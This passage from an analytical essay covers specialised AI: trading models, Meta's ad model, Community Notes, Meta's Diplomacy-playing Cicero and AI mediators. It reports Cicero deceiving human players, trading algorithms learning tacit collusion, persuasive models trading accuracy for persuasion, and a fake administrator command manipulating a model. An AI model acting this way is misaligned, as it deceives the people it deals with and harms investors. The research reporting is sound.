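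This matters for differential development because chips and researchers devoted to trading aren't available for other work. XTX has committed more than £400 million to charity since 2020, much of it for mathematics, but this giving depends on the owners' wishes rather than on demand for trading.

### Why general-purpose models haven't taken over

Trading firms haven't followed Ricursive into general-purpose models, and speed is the clearest reason. Ron Minsky of Jane Street says that some of its strategies must respond in under 100 nanoseconds. Blockworks estimates that an advanced language model might be a million times slower, which would mean about a tenth of a second, far too slow for these trades.

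Slower trades leave more room for large models, but firms must still balance accuracy against speed. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading, another firm that builds its own models, told an interviewer that language models are good at predicting prices a minute ahead but too slow for anyone to profit from the predictions. A larger model may predict better but finish too late, so his firm looks for the best accuracy it can get at each speed.

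Data are another reason. General-purpose models learn mainly from text, images and computer code, while trading firms have petabytes of precisely timed quotes and orders and no reason to share them. A firm also needs a model that its rivals don't have. If every firm could rent a model that predicted prices, they would all trade on its predictions, and prices would adjust until there was little left to earn.

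Blockworks goes further, claiming that even Anthropic's Mythos isn't good enough to turn years of financial data into a two-minute forecast. It doesn't cite a test, so the claim could be wrong, or could soon become wrong. General-purpose models are already useful for tasks that support trading, such as writing software or reading company reports. They have a much better chance of replacing narrow systems for investments held for months, where a tenth of a second makes no difference.

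### GEM, the model behind Meta's advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its money by choosing which advertisements to show each person. Its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) is meant to predict clicks and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants). It learns from what people do on Meta's apps, including the advertisements they click on and the ordinary posts they look at.

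GEM is too big to make each choice itself. Meta's systems have to find and rank thousands of advertisements within milliseconds, so the company splits the work:

1. A large model processes each person's history, which can run to thousands of events, and stores a compact numerical summary in advance.
2. GEM passes what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models, partly by training them to match its predictions. This is called knowledge distillation.
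3. When someone opens the app, a small model combines the stored summary with recent activity and the available advertisements, and ranks them.

The second step works because a prediction can carry more information than an outcome. Suppose two people each see an advertisement for a tent and neither clicks. The record is identical for both, but GEM might give one a 4% chance of clicking and the other 0.1%. A small model trained on those percentages gets a useful distinction that is missing from the record. GEM's predictions can become outdated, so Meta also trains a small correction using the latest results. Meta claims its combination of methods transfers knowledge twice as effectively as standard distillation.

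Meta credits GEM with 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025. In a later account, cumulative gains of 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook are attributed jointly to several changes in Meta's models. These figures probably overlap with the earlier ones, so adding them together would count some gains twice. Outsiders can't check any of this, but the figures are believable because Meta can show different versions of its system to different groups of users and compare conversions.

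Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, including $196.2 billion from advertising. If a 1% gain in conversions raised advertising revenue by 1%, it would be worth about $2.0 billion a year, roughly 60 times what Ricursive spent to develop Ripple.

Meta would probably not receive the full $2.0 billion, because advertisers bid for space, and one who gets 1% more sales might keep some of the benefit instead of bidding 1% more. Meta's average price per advertisement rose 9% in 2025, while the number it showed rose 12%. Better predictions may have pushed up the price, but so may a strong economy or more competition between advertisers. Even a tenth of the $2.0 billion would pay for a large team of engineers.

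Meta has kept expanding GEM. In its 2026 account of the training, Meta reports using several thousand of the latest GPUs and four times as much computing as 12 months earlier. It also doubled the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that training uses, to between 20% and 25%. GEM has trillions of parameters, but most are entries in look-up tables, and each prediction uses only a few of them, so its parameter count can't be compared directly with a language model's.

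Meta couldn't directly reuse software for training language models either. People's histories range from hundreds of events to tens of thousands, and padding them all to the same length would waste up to half the computation, so Meta had to write its own software. It did borrow the general design of language models, along with the observation that predictions improve steadily as computation multiplies. Research on general-purpose models therefore improved Meta's narrow model but didn't remove the need for it.

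Advertising can't show whether money or data matters more, because Meta has enormous amounts of both. Trading is a slightly better test. Trading results come quickly but are so noisy that a small firm can learn little from them. Firms have still spent billions to extract something useful, as the revenue account predicts. But markets automatically record every trade and price, and without such unusually good data, the same money might have achieved much less.

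### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Better price forecasts don't make mass-casualty weapons easier to develop, whereas better toxicity predictors might. The danger researchers have studied most is that trading systems could learn to collude without anyone telling them to.

Suppose a few traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. If they all rush to buy, the price jumps and most of the profit disappears. If they all buy slowly, each earns more, but each would gain by buying a little faster than the others. Human traders would find it hard to hold back without some kind of agreement.

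Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether algorithms could collude in a simulated market. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimated earnings for each action in each situation. The program updates the table after every trade and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The programs couldn't communicate, and the only history they used was the previous period's price and asset value. They still learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition.

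This happened in two ways. In markets with little noise and fairly inefficient prices, the programs learned a form of punishment. If the price moved further than expected, which suggested that somebody had traded too much, they all traded aggressively and everyone's profits fell. This threat kept them cautious the rest of the time.

In noisier or more efficient markets, punishment didn't work, but the programs still became cautious because of a flaw in how they learn. Aggressive trading has more variable results. If a program tries it and has bad luck, it may give the strategy a low estimate, stop using it and never correct the estimate. If it has good luck, it keeps using the strategy, and later results soon bring the estimate down. Over time, the programs all tend to drop aggressive strategies, so they all profit. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

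Less noise makes collusion by punishment easier but weakens collusion that comes from bad learning, so a regulator who reduces noise could help one market and harm another. Under both kinds of collusion, other investors lose money and prices become less informative.

Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, and real markets may well behave differently. All the simulated traders used the same simple algorithm with the same settings. The paper suggests that real firms might also settle on basic algorithms, because if one firm upgraded, the rest would follow and everyone's profits would disappear. But XTX and Jane Street are spending billions to get ahead of each other, which looks much more like the race that the researchers expect firms to avoid.

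Other simulations have produced different results. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making: Competition without Collusion*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) studied programs that compete to quote prices. One program, which could adapt its own incentives, won most of the market while reducing its rivals' earnings less than a more aggressive competitor did. Whether algorithms collude seems to depend heavily on the market and on how their designers set them up.

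In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" on the grounds that it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there isn't one. This is a fair point about language and perhaps about guilt, but an investor who gets a worse price loses the same amount whatever it is called. If the law requires an agreement, it may not cover this kind of harm.

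A more ordinary danger may be that similar systems make the same mistake at the same time. Markets can cope with many foolish traders if their errors are unrelated and cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that models with similar training data, or copies of one model, may make related errors. Private, narrow models could help by keeping firms different. But if only a few firms can afford them, a mistake by any one of those firms would matter more.

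### Predicting clicks and changing minds

GEM is trained to find people who are likely to buy a product, not to make anyone believe anything, which people sometimes fear advertising systems can already do. Finding a person who is likely to buy a tent is different from making someone want a tent, and an example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ.

A shop can show its tent advertisement to one of two groups of 1,000 people. Among keen campers, 50 will buy a tent after seeing it, but 45 of them would have bought one anyway. Among occasional walkers, 20 will buy one, and only 8 of them would have done so without the advertisement. A system that predicts purchases would pick the campers, even though the advertisement would add 5 sales among them and 12 among the walkers.

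Meta could train a system to look for the 12 instead of the 50 by randomly withholding advertisements from some people and comparing the results. Its apps had 3.58 billion users on an average day in December 2025, so it could run such experiments on a scale no university could match. But the system would be learning how to sell tents, and changing someone's politics is presumably harder.

The best evidence on AI and political persuasion comes from studies of language models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, and the researchers measured how much a conversation with a model shifted opinion compared with a control group. Talking to a model was considerably more persuasive than reading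 a short message from one.

A model's persuasiveness came mostly from extra training for that purpose, which raised its effect by up to 51%, and from its instructions, which raised it by up to 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with apparent facts and evidence. Not all of these were true, since the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point on average.

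This last result matters most for advertising. Meta has detailed knowledge of individuals that other companies lack, and such knowledge seems to add little to political persuasion. The result isn't conclusive, because the experiments used some personal details and stated opinions rather than years of data on someone's behaviour.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), a model arguing for Kamala Harris two months before the 2024 American election moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the effect researchers had measured for traditional political advertisements in the two previous elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

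These are large effects for a short conversation, but the participants had agreed to have one. Most people scroll past an advertisement in a second or two, and a campaign can't easily get millions of opponents to argue with its chatbot. The advertising industry could help, since its business is finding people and getting their attention. A popular chatbot funded by advertising would combine that reach with the ability to persuade, and its owner would have a commercial reason to make the conversation persuasive. So far, though, spending on GEM has mainly improved predictions of what people will click on, while the persuasive ability has come from general-purpose models that companies built for other reasons.

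### Community Notes

Methods for predicting what people like are also used in Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers attach corrections or context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate these notes. The ratings determine which notes are shown, but not through a simple vote, because that would let the larger political camp decide.

The solution uses matrix factorization, a technique that online shops and film services use to recommend products. Wojcik and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Birdwatch*. The basic version predicts the rating that person u will give to note n as

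rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where μ is the average level of all ratings, i_u is how generous the person is, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term stands for viewpoint. It is positive if the person and the note lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways. Nobody labels anyone as left or right, as the program works out the viewpoints from patterns in the ratings.

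A film service would use the whole formula to predict what each customer will enjoy. Community Notes instead ranks notes by i_n alone, the part of their appeal that viewpoint can't explain. The program is also designed to attribute a note's popularity to viewpoint where it can, rather than to a high i_n.

Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp (f_u = 1) and 20% to the other (f_u = −1), and μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for everyone. The numbers in this example are invented, except 0.40, which was the original threshold for showing a note.

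| | i_n | f_n | Rating from larger camp | Rating from smaller camp | Average rating | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | No |
| Broadly useful note | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 | Yes |

The partisan note has the higher average and would win a vote, but only the broadly useful one appears.

The Community Notes algorithm is a modest example of a capability relevant to coordination, since it finds statements that people from opposing camps can accept. It cost little to build because the recommendation industry had already developed the mathematics for its own purposes. X published the code, and Meta began testing notes with the same algorithm in 2025. No customer pays to see a note, so an advertising company has only indirect reasons to maintain the system, such as protecting its reputation and keeping users.

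Notes can take hours to collect enough ratings, and many people have already seen the post by then. On the most divisive subjects, a correct note may never win support from both sides. The method can also only choose among notes that people have already written, so it can't propose a compromise or identify what either camp would give up to get one.

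## Diplomacy and the Cicero system

Meta's advertising business has also paid for research with no obvious customer. In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy, in which players spend most of their time negotiating. Cicero could propose a deal in plain English, adjust it after a reply and then act on it, which is an early form of a capability relevant to coordination. Companies do buy software to negotiate with suppliers, but there was no existing demand for a system that forms alliances between great powers.

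### A game of promises

In Diplomacy, each of seven players controls a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. On each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs, then submit their orders at the same time. Armies and fleets are equally strong, so an attack usually succeeds only if another unit supports it, and that unit often belongs to another player. Everybody therefore needs allies, but no promise is binding, and players see each other's orders only when it is too late to change their own.

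The game suits AI research much better than real diplomacy does, because a program can score it by counting supply centres and good records already existed. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) reports that Meta's team obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy, a website where hobbyists play for fun, unpaid. About 40,000 of the games included the players' messages, almost 13 million in all.

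Cicero couldn't learn from the score alone, because it had to learn how people play as well as how to win. A chess program can become unbeatable by playing against copies of itself, without any human examples. The same approach had produced a superhuman program for a two-player version of Diplomacy without talking. But the approach did badly in games with several humans, because potential allies couldn't make sense of how the program played.

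### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

Cicero began each turn by predicting what the other players would do. One model, trained on the human games, estimated how likely a person was to make each move, given the board and the conversation so far. Cicero then adjusted these estimates, because people also tend to do what benefits them. In simplified form,

probability of a move ∝ τ × exp(Q / λ),

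where τ (tau) is the probability from the human games, Q is the move's expected value to the player, and λ (lambda) sets how closely the prediction sticks to human habits. Suppose an ally has promised to stay out of your territory. The human games suggest a 90% chance that the ally keeps the promise and a 10% chance of an attack, but attacking would raise the ally's expected value by 0.2. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 12%. With λ at 0.1, it is 45%. Cicero could therefore take a promise seriously without trusting it blindly.

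Next, Cicero planned its own move by looking for the best response to those predictions. It gave very little weight (λ = 0.003) to a model of what a human would do after the same conversation. If that model gave the promised move a 90% chance and a betrayal 1%, Cicero would still choose the betrayal whenever it raised Cicero's expected value by more than 0.0135, a small gain on a scale from 0 to 1.

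A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, then wrote messages to fit the plan. The team had labelled each message in the model's training data with the moves it implied for the sender and the recipient. During a game, the planner supplied those moves and the language model put them into words. For the recipient, Cicero chose the move that helped Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly make. Experts who rated sample messages found that 93% fitted the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that had no information about the plan or the board.

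Finally, several filters removed bad messages. A set of 16 classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter removed messages that contradicted the plan. A third estimated whether sending a message would hurt Cicero's position, for example by warning a player about an attack.

### Strong tactics, weaker persuasion

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022 without telling the other players it was a machine. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It also won a tournament with 21 participants.

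Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero's play human-level, which is fair. The games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, and the team suspected that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which players had ten minutes and were told that they would face a machine. Each of the 24 games had two to four humans, with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 games, which the researchers take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. Cicero's advantage looks real, but smaller than 20 wins to 4 suggests.

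Cicero was much less impressive as a negotiator. When it suggested a move that a human hadn't already planned, it persuaded them 10.9% of the time, while humans persuaded each other 21.1% of the time. In a separate set of 180 games, all players were copies of Cicero, and the researchers varied how some of them communicated. The best type of message gained about 0.2 supply centres over random messages copied from old games, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Humans might respond more to words than copies of Cicero do. Still, the case for calling Cicero superhuman rests on its tactics, and it was weaker at negotiation, the ability a foreign ministry would want most.

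### Why an honest design still deceived people

Meta's team tried to make Cicero honest. In an online question-and-answer session, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change a planned move but did not intentionally lie to opponents.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game records and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. Park and colleagues point out that a change of mind can't explain this, because the plan with Germany came first. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

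The design suggests how this could happen without any component aimed at deception. The planner controlled Cicero's intended move only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model worked from a prediction of what a human would do, so a promise about the future might have been unrelated to what the planner would choose. Small talk was also unrelated to the plan, and a model that imitates human chat will sometimes mention having a girlfriend.

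Cicero may still have been more reliable than the people it played against. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in 0.76% of its messages to humans and in 1.5% of messages between humans. These rates are rough because only about half of the cases their software flagged were real. Yet the human players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other humans. A mediator suspected of lying this often would struggle to find clients, even if it usually kept its word.

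### Research without a product

Meta released Cicero's code and models. It hoped that similar technology would one day negotiate for people in the metaverse, its planned virtual world. A spokesperson later described Cicero as purely a research project and said that Meta had no plans to use it in products. No one else appears to have turned it into a product.

Some of the people and ideas behind Cicero moved to general-purpose models. Noam Brown, one of its lead researchers, went to OpenAI, where he shares credit for o1, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. Academic groups continued to work on Diplomacy. *DipLLM* (2025) adapted a language model to the version without talking, and the model won 22% of its games against older programs, including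 a simplified Cicero, where an even share would be 14%.

Meta may have stopped because Cicero lacked customers, but the timing was also unlucky. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days after Meta announced Cicero, and a specialised system that could talk about one board game soon looked dated, whether or not it had buyers.

Expected revenue poorly explains why Meta built Cicero, since there was no market for it. The availability of data explains it better, because Diplomacy had millions of recorded messages and a clear score. But the project also needed a company with large profits from other business, and Meta didn't have to continue the work to keep earning those profits.

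### General-purpose models at the same table

By 2025, ordinary language models could play complete games of Diplomacy with no special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and passes messages between models. Each model they tested played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 did best. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, a high rate given that the instructions listed the legal moves.

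Some of the models' weakness came from their instructions. Models wasted many turns by not moving their units. When the researchers forcefully told Devstral-Small to attack, it won nine games out of ten instead of three. Every's *To improve LLMs, coach them like athletes in an arena* describes the same effect in GPT-5, which went from an easy victim to a serious contender. ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest* reports that Claude models often kept the peace at the expense of winning. This tendency is a weakness in Diplomacy but might be useful in an adviser to a real foreign minister.

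Duffy and colleagues also found that the small model Mistral-Small could be manipulated, a problem that matters outside the game. They had one model try to win over six hostile players, all run by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked considerably better than appeals to reason or fairness. A fake administrator's command to obey succeeded about as often as the best of these methods and shifted loyalties more than twice as far. Stronger models may resist such tricks, but a government would want proof before letting one negotiate.

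These games had no human players, so we can't tell from them whether the models would beat Cicero or a human expert. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists Gemini 3 Pro first with a normalised score of 60%, just ahead of o3 at 58%. The leading models in that table date from 2025, and general-purpose models have improved a lot since. The best current ones can very likely match Cicero's conversation. Whether they can match its tactics is harder to guess, because Cicero had a dedicated planner.

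The difference in cost is clearer. Duffy and colleagues estimate that a complete game with a small model costs about $1, and that testing a model over 20 games costs between $15 and $250. This approach did not require collecting 13 million messages first, as Cicero did. As with Ripple, customers with other uses in mind had already paid to develop most of the ability.

### What foreign ministries buy

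Foreign ministries spend money on AI, mostly for paperwork. The largest published example is the US State Department's chatbot for its own staff. The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which finances computing projects across the US government, put $18.2 million into the department's generative AI starting in May 2024. TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* reports that the chatbot has reached 62,000 employees, who use it for research and drafting documents such as diplomatic cables. The department produced about 6,300 cables a day in 2023.

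TMF expects the tool to save nearly 2 million hours of work in 2026, worth $94 million. It also reports that users save an average of two hours a week. That average probably describes the more enthusiastic users, because if all 62,000 employees saved that much, the total would be more than 6 million hours a year. Even 2 million hours would make the project a bargain, which helps explain why the department bought a writing tool first.

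Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job panels* (2025) describes StateChat, the department's in-house chatbot, which runs on technology from Palantir and Microsoft. The department planned to use it to choose members of the panels that decide on promotions. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) describes similarly practical tools in other countries, including a British system that drafts replies to emails about lost passports and an AI-generated spokesperson that reads out consular statements for Ukraine.

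Work on negotiation itself is at an earlier stage. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built a program called Strategic Headwinds to look for terms that could end the war in Ukraine. WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) explains that researchers used hundreds of peace treaties and news articles about each side's position to train a model that searches for areas where the two sides might agree.

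The lab also worked with Scale AI on a test of how models respond to international crises. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had models choose between responses to invented scenarios. WBGO reports that GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of them, while the most aggressive models escalated in up to 45%. All the models recommended tougher action to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China.

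CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that the smaller of two Meta Llama models tended to escalate, while the larger tended to calm things down. The company that built a model may therefore not explain its leanings, although one military strategist blamed the companies when speaking to WBGO. The benchmark measures a model's preferences, and doesn't show whether its advice to a ministry would be good.

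### Defence ministries have more to spend

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded the CSIS work on diplomacy. In July 2025 the same office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Planning is one of the military's intended uses. Earlier that year the Pentagon had given Scale AI a multimillion-dollar contract for Thunderforge, a system of AI agents that helps commanders plan operations.

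| Project | Source of money | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| State Department's generative AI | TMF | $18.2 million |
| Part of a university's Diplomacy-playing agent | Pentagon research agency | $240,000 |
| General-purpose AI from four companies | Pentagon | Up to $800 million |
| Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence, targeting and planning | Pentagon | Up to about $1.3 billion |

These amounts aren't strictly comparable. The two largest are ceilings that the Pentagon may never reach, and they cover much more than planning. The Pentagon is also far bigger than the State Department, and the amounts per person are close. The Pentagon's four contracts come to roughly $270 for each of its three million or so service members and civilians, while the State Department's project comes to about $230 for each of its 80,000 employees.

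Software costs about the same to develop however many people use it, so a customer's total spending matters more to a builder than its spending per person. A company that wants to sell a custom planning system to a government will approach the defence ministry first.

The military also funds much of the research on machine negotiation. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a programme based on Diplomacy in 2021, a year before Cicero. It was called Stabilizing Hostilities through Arbitration and Diplomatic Engagement, but was meant to help military commanders with strategic decisions and deception, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers to use gaming concepts and artificial intelligence* (2021). The $240,000 in the table paid for 18 months of work on predicting and planning moves, according to the University of Maryland's *SPADE*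 (2022). DARPA also supported Wongkamjan and colleagues, and the US Air Force has a project with MIT on AI agents that resolve conflicts.

Some government demand supports peaceful uses, but the buyer still affects what gets built. A model that predicts how a rival will respond to an offer can help a diplomat find a compromise or a general find a threat that works. A defence ministry has good reason to pay for both uses, but it will probably test the military one more thoroughly.

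### What more money would fix

The shortage of recorded negotiations is the easiest problem to solve with money. Hundreds of peace treaties are few examples compared with 40,000 games, and a treaty doesn't show what each side offered, refused or bluffed about. The CSIS team saw the effect of thin data when it prompted a model about deterrence in the Arctic and got a suggestion to arrest Indigenous people for throwing snowballs.

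Slunkin, a former diplomat, proposes training models on declassified archives and completed negotiations. A government could also pay people to negotiate in realistic exercises and record everything. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid each player at least $70 for a three-hour game. At that rate, paying seven players in each of 40,000 games would cost about $20 million, slightly more than the State Department's chatbot project. Professional diplomats would charge much more than hobbyists, but a large government could afford ten times that amount. General-purpose models might also need far fewer examples than Cicero did.

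Secrecy is harder to overcome with money. Part of TMF's investment went on bringing AI inside the State Department's protected systems, but no amount of spending on secure computers can persuade two rival governments to reveal their real minimum terms to the same machine. Declassified records cover only the past, and open countries publish more of them than closed ones do. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told WBGO that this imbalance gives America's adversaries an advantage, because they can train models on American material and offer little in return.

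Diplomats' doubts are partly about a lack of evidence, which could be addressed by funding tests. A ministry could have its negotiators rehearse with and without a model and compare how well they do. Other doubts would probably remain even if the model helped. Stefan Heumann, who directs a Berlin think tank, argues that personal relationships between leaders can change the course of talks and that AI can't replicate them. Slunkin expects negotiation to be the hardest diplomatic job to hand over entirely, partly because diplomats must also negotiate with their own side.

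The biggest obstacle is that there is no agreed way to score a treaty. Signatures are easy to count, but vague or unfair agreements can get signed too. Heumann's example is the Munich agreement of 1938, which looked like de-escalation at the time but led to catastrophe. Whether a peace lasts is a better measure, but it takes years to observe and depends on much besides the text. Slunkin imagines diplomats using a future system that predicts a certain package of concessions will make a deal 34% more likely, but it is hard to see how anyone could check that number.

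Suppose half of all ceasefires last five years, and a new tool raises that to 60%. There are too few wars to detect even this valuable improvement reliably, because researchers would need nearly 400 ceasefires negotiated with the tool and as many without it. They would also have to wait five years for the results.

Funders could pay for a substitute, such as a negotiation exercise in which the organisers give each side a private list of what it wants and how much each item is worth, then calculate whether the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred. *TradeWar* (2026), partly funded by a Chinese public science fund, offers a simplified setting of this general kind, in which language models bargain over trade. The paper warns that its results aren't meant for real policy. A model trained on such exercises could become superhuman at them and still give bad advice in a real negotiation,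 where governments don't know exactly what they want or change their minds halfway through. AlphaChip had the same problem, even though its score was much simpler.

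## Mediation and commercial bargaining

Google DeepMind trained an AI mediator for political disagreements using people's ratings of how strongly they agreed with a paragraph. People can give such a rating within a minute, whereas nobody can quickly score a peace treaty. Software that bargains with a company's suppliers has an even simpler score, the money the company saves. In both cases, the software estimates what people want and proposes something they might accept, but only the companies have an obvious reason to pay for it.

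### How the Habermas Machine works

DeepMind named its mediator the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. A group of about five takes a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spends roughly 15 minutes on it:

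1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, about 65 words on average.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, each meant to express what the members have in common.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings like votes in an election. The drafts that do best go to the group, whose members rank them for real.
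5. Everyone privately criticises the winning statement. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group votes again.

The counting rule must handle near-duplicates, because one model writes all the drafts. Suppose three people in a group of five want to try voting at 16 in local elections, two want no change, and the model has written three slightly different versions of the local-elections idea. If each person voted for one favourite draft, the three versions might get one vote each, and "no change" would win with two. The Habermas Machine instead uses a rule that compares drafts in pairs. Each local-elections draft beats "no change" by three votes to two, so one of them wins.

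DeepMind's team removed parts of the system to see what difference they made. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that predicting and counting the votes in this imaginary election did the most to produce statements that people endorsed.

### Better than trained amateurs

To compare the machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to be the mediator. The mediators got some training in writing group statements and a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

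The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words against 105, and participants tended to like longer ones. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

This doesn't make the Habermas Machine superhuman, because it was compared with ordinary participants rather than professional mediators. Tessler and colleagues emphasize its speed more. It writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

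The team also measured whether people moved closer together, scoring agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. A four-to-one split scores 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20, so one person changing sides in a group of five usually moves the score by 40 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly the effect of one person changing sides in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%.

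Groups that read each other's opinions without a mediator didn't move closer together. But opinions also seemed to converge in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having any mediator.

The system's statements gave weight to minority opinions rather than reflecting only the majority view. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions almost exactly that weight. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36%. People's own views still shifted towards the majority more often than away from it.

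The team repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

The machine can't check facts or keep people on topic, so a group with ill-informed opinions may get an ill-informed statement. The participants also had nothing to lose. Endorsing a paragraph about immigration is much easier than giving up territory or money, and the experiments didn't test how the machine would do when people have to give something up to reach agreement.

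### What critics and later systems found

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. Most of the later critical work is about what the result means.

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a letter to *Science* that participants may trust the machine because they mistakenly believe it is objective, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. People chose the counting rule and the training data, and different choices could have produced different statements. The concern is reasonable because DeepMind had told participants that an algorithm wrote the group statements. A simple test would be to show the same statements to two sets of groups and tell one set that a person wrote them.

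A more basic criticism is that the machine has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, so training a machine to maximise endorsement may work against the debate he had in mind. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives people a secondary role. The DeepMind team replies to the first point that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. That is true of a good statement, but the machine is rewarded for approval whether or not the statement is useful.

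The problem could get worse in larger groups. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising endorsement among thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time until one is left. People could check the statement at each level. Nobody has yet shown that this works with real groups.

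Another way to include more people is to let AI take part on their behalf. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where each user has an AI representative. The representative interviews the user, remembers the answers and joins debates while the user is away. Representatives write opinions, propose statements and rank them, and the website picks the winning statement with a ranked voting rule. Users can correct anything their representative has written.

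The representatives tended to sound alike. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each debate were, with 1 meaning practically identical. Opinions that representatives wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when they had first interviewed the user about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Representatives that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, and longer user profiles didn't make opinions more varied. If representatives mostly repeat what their models would have said anyway, an apparent consensus among them is weak evidence of what the users think.

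### AI for peace mediators

Peace mediators have started to use AI, mainly to hear from more people. The United Nations has consulted hundreds of people at a time in Yemen and Libya through Remesh, a commercial platform where participants write answers and vote on each other's. Companies use it for market research, so the UN could adopt it without paying for its development.

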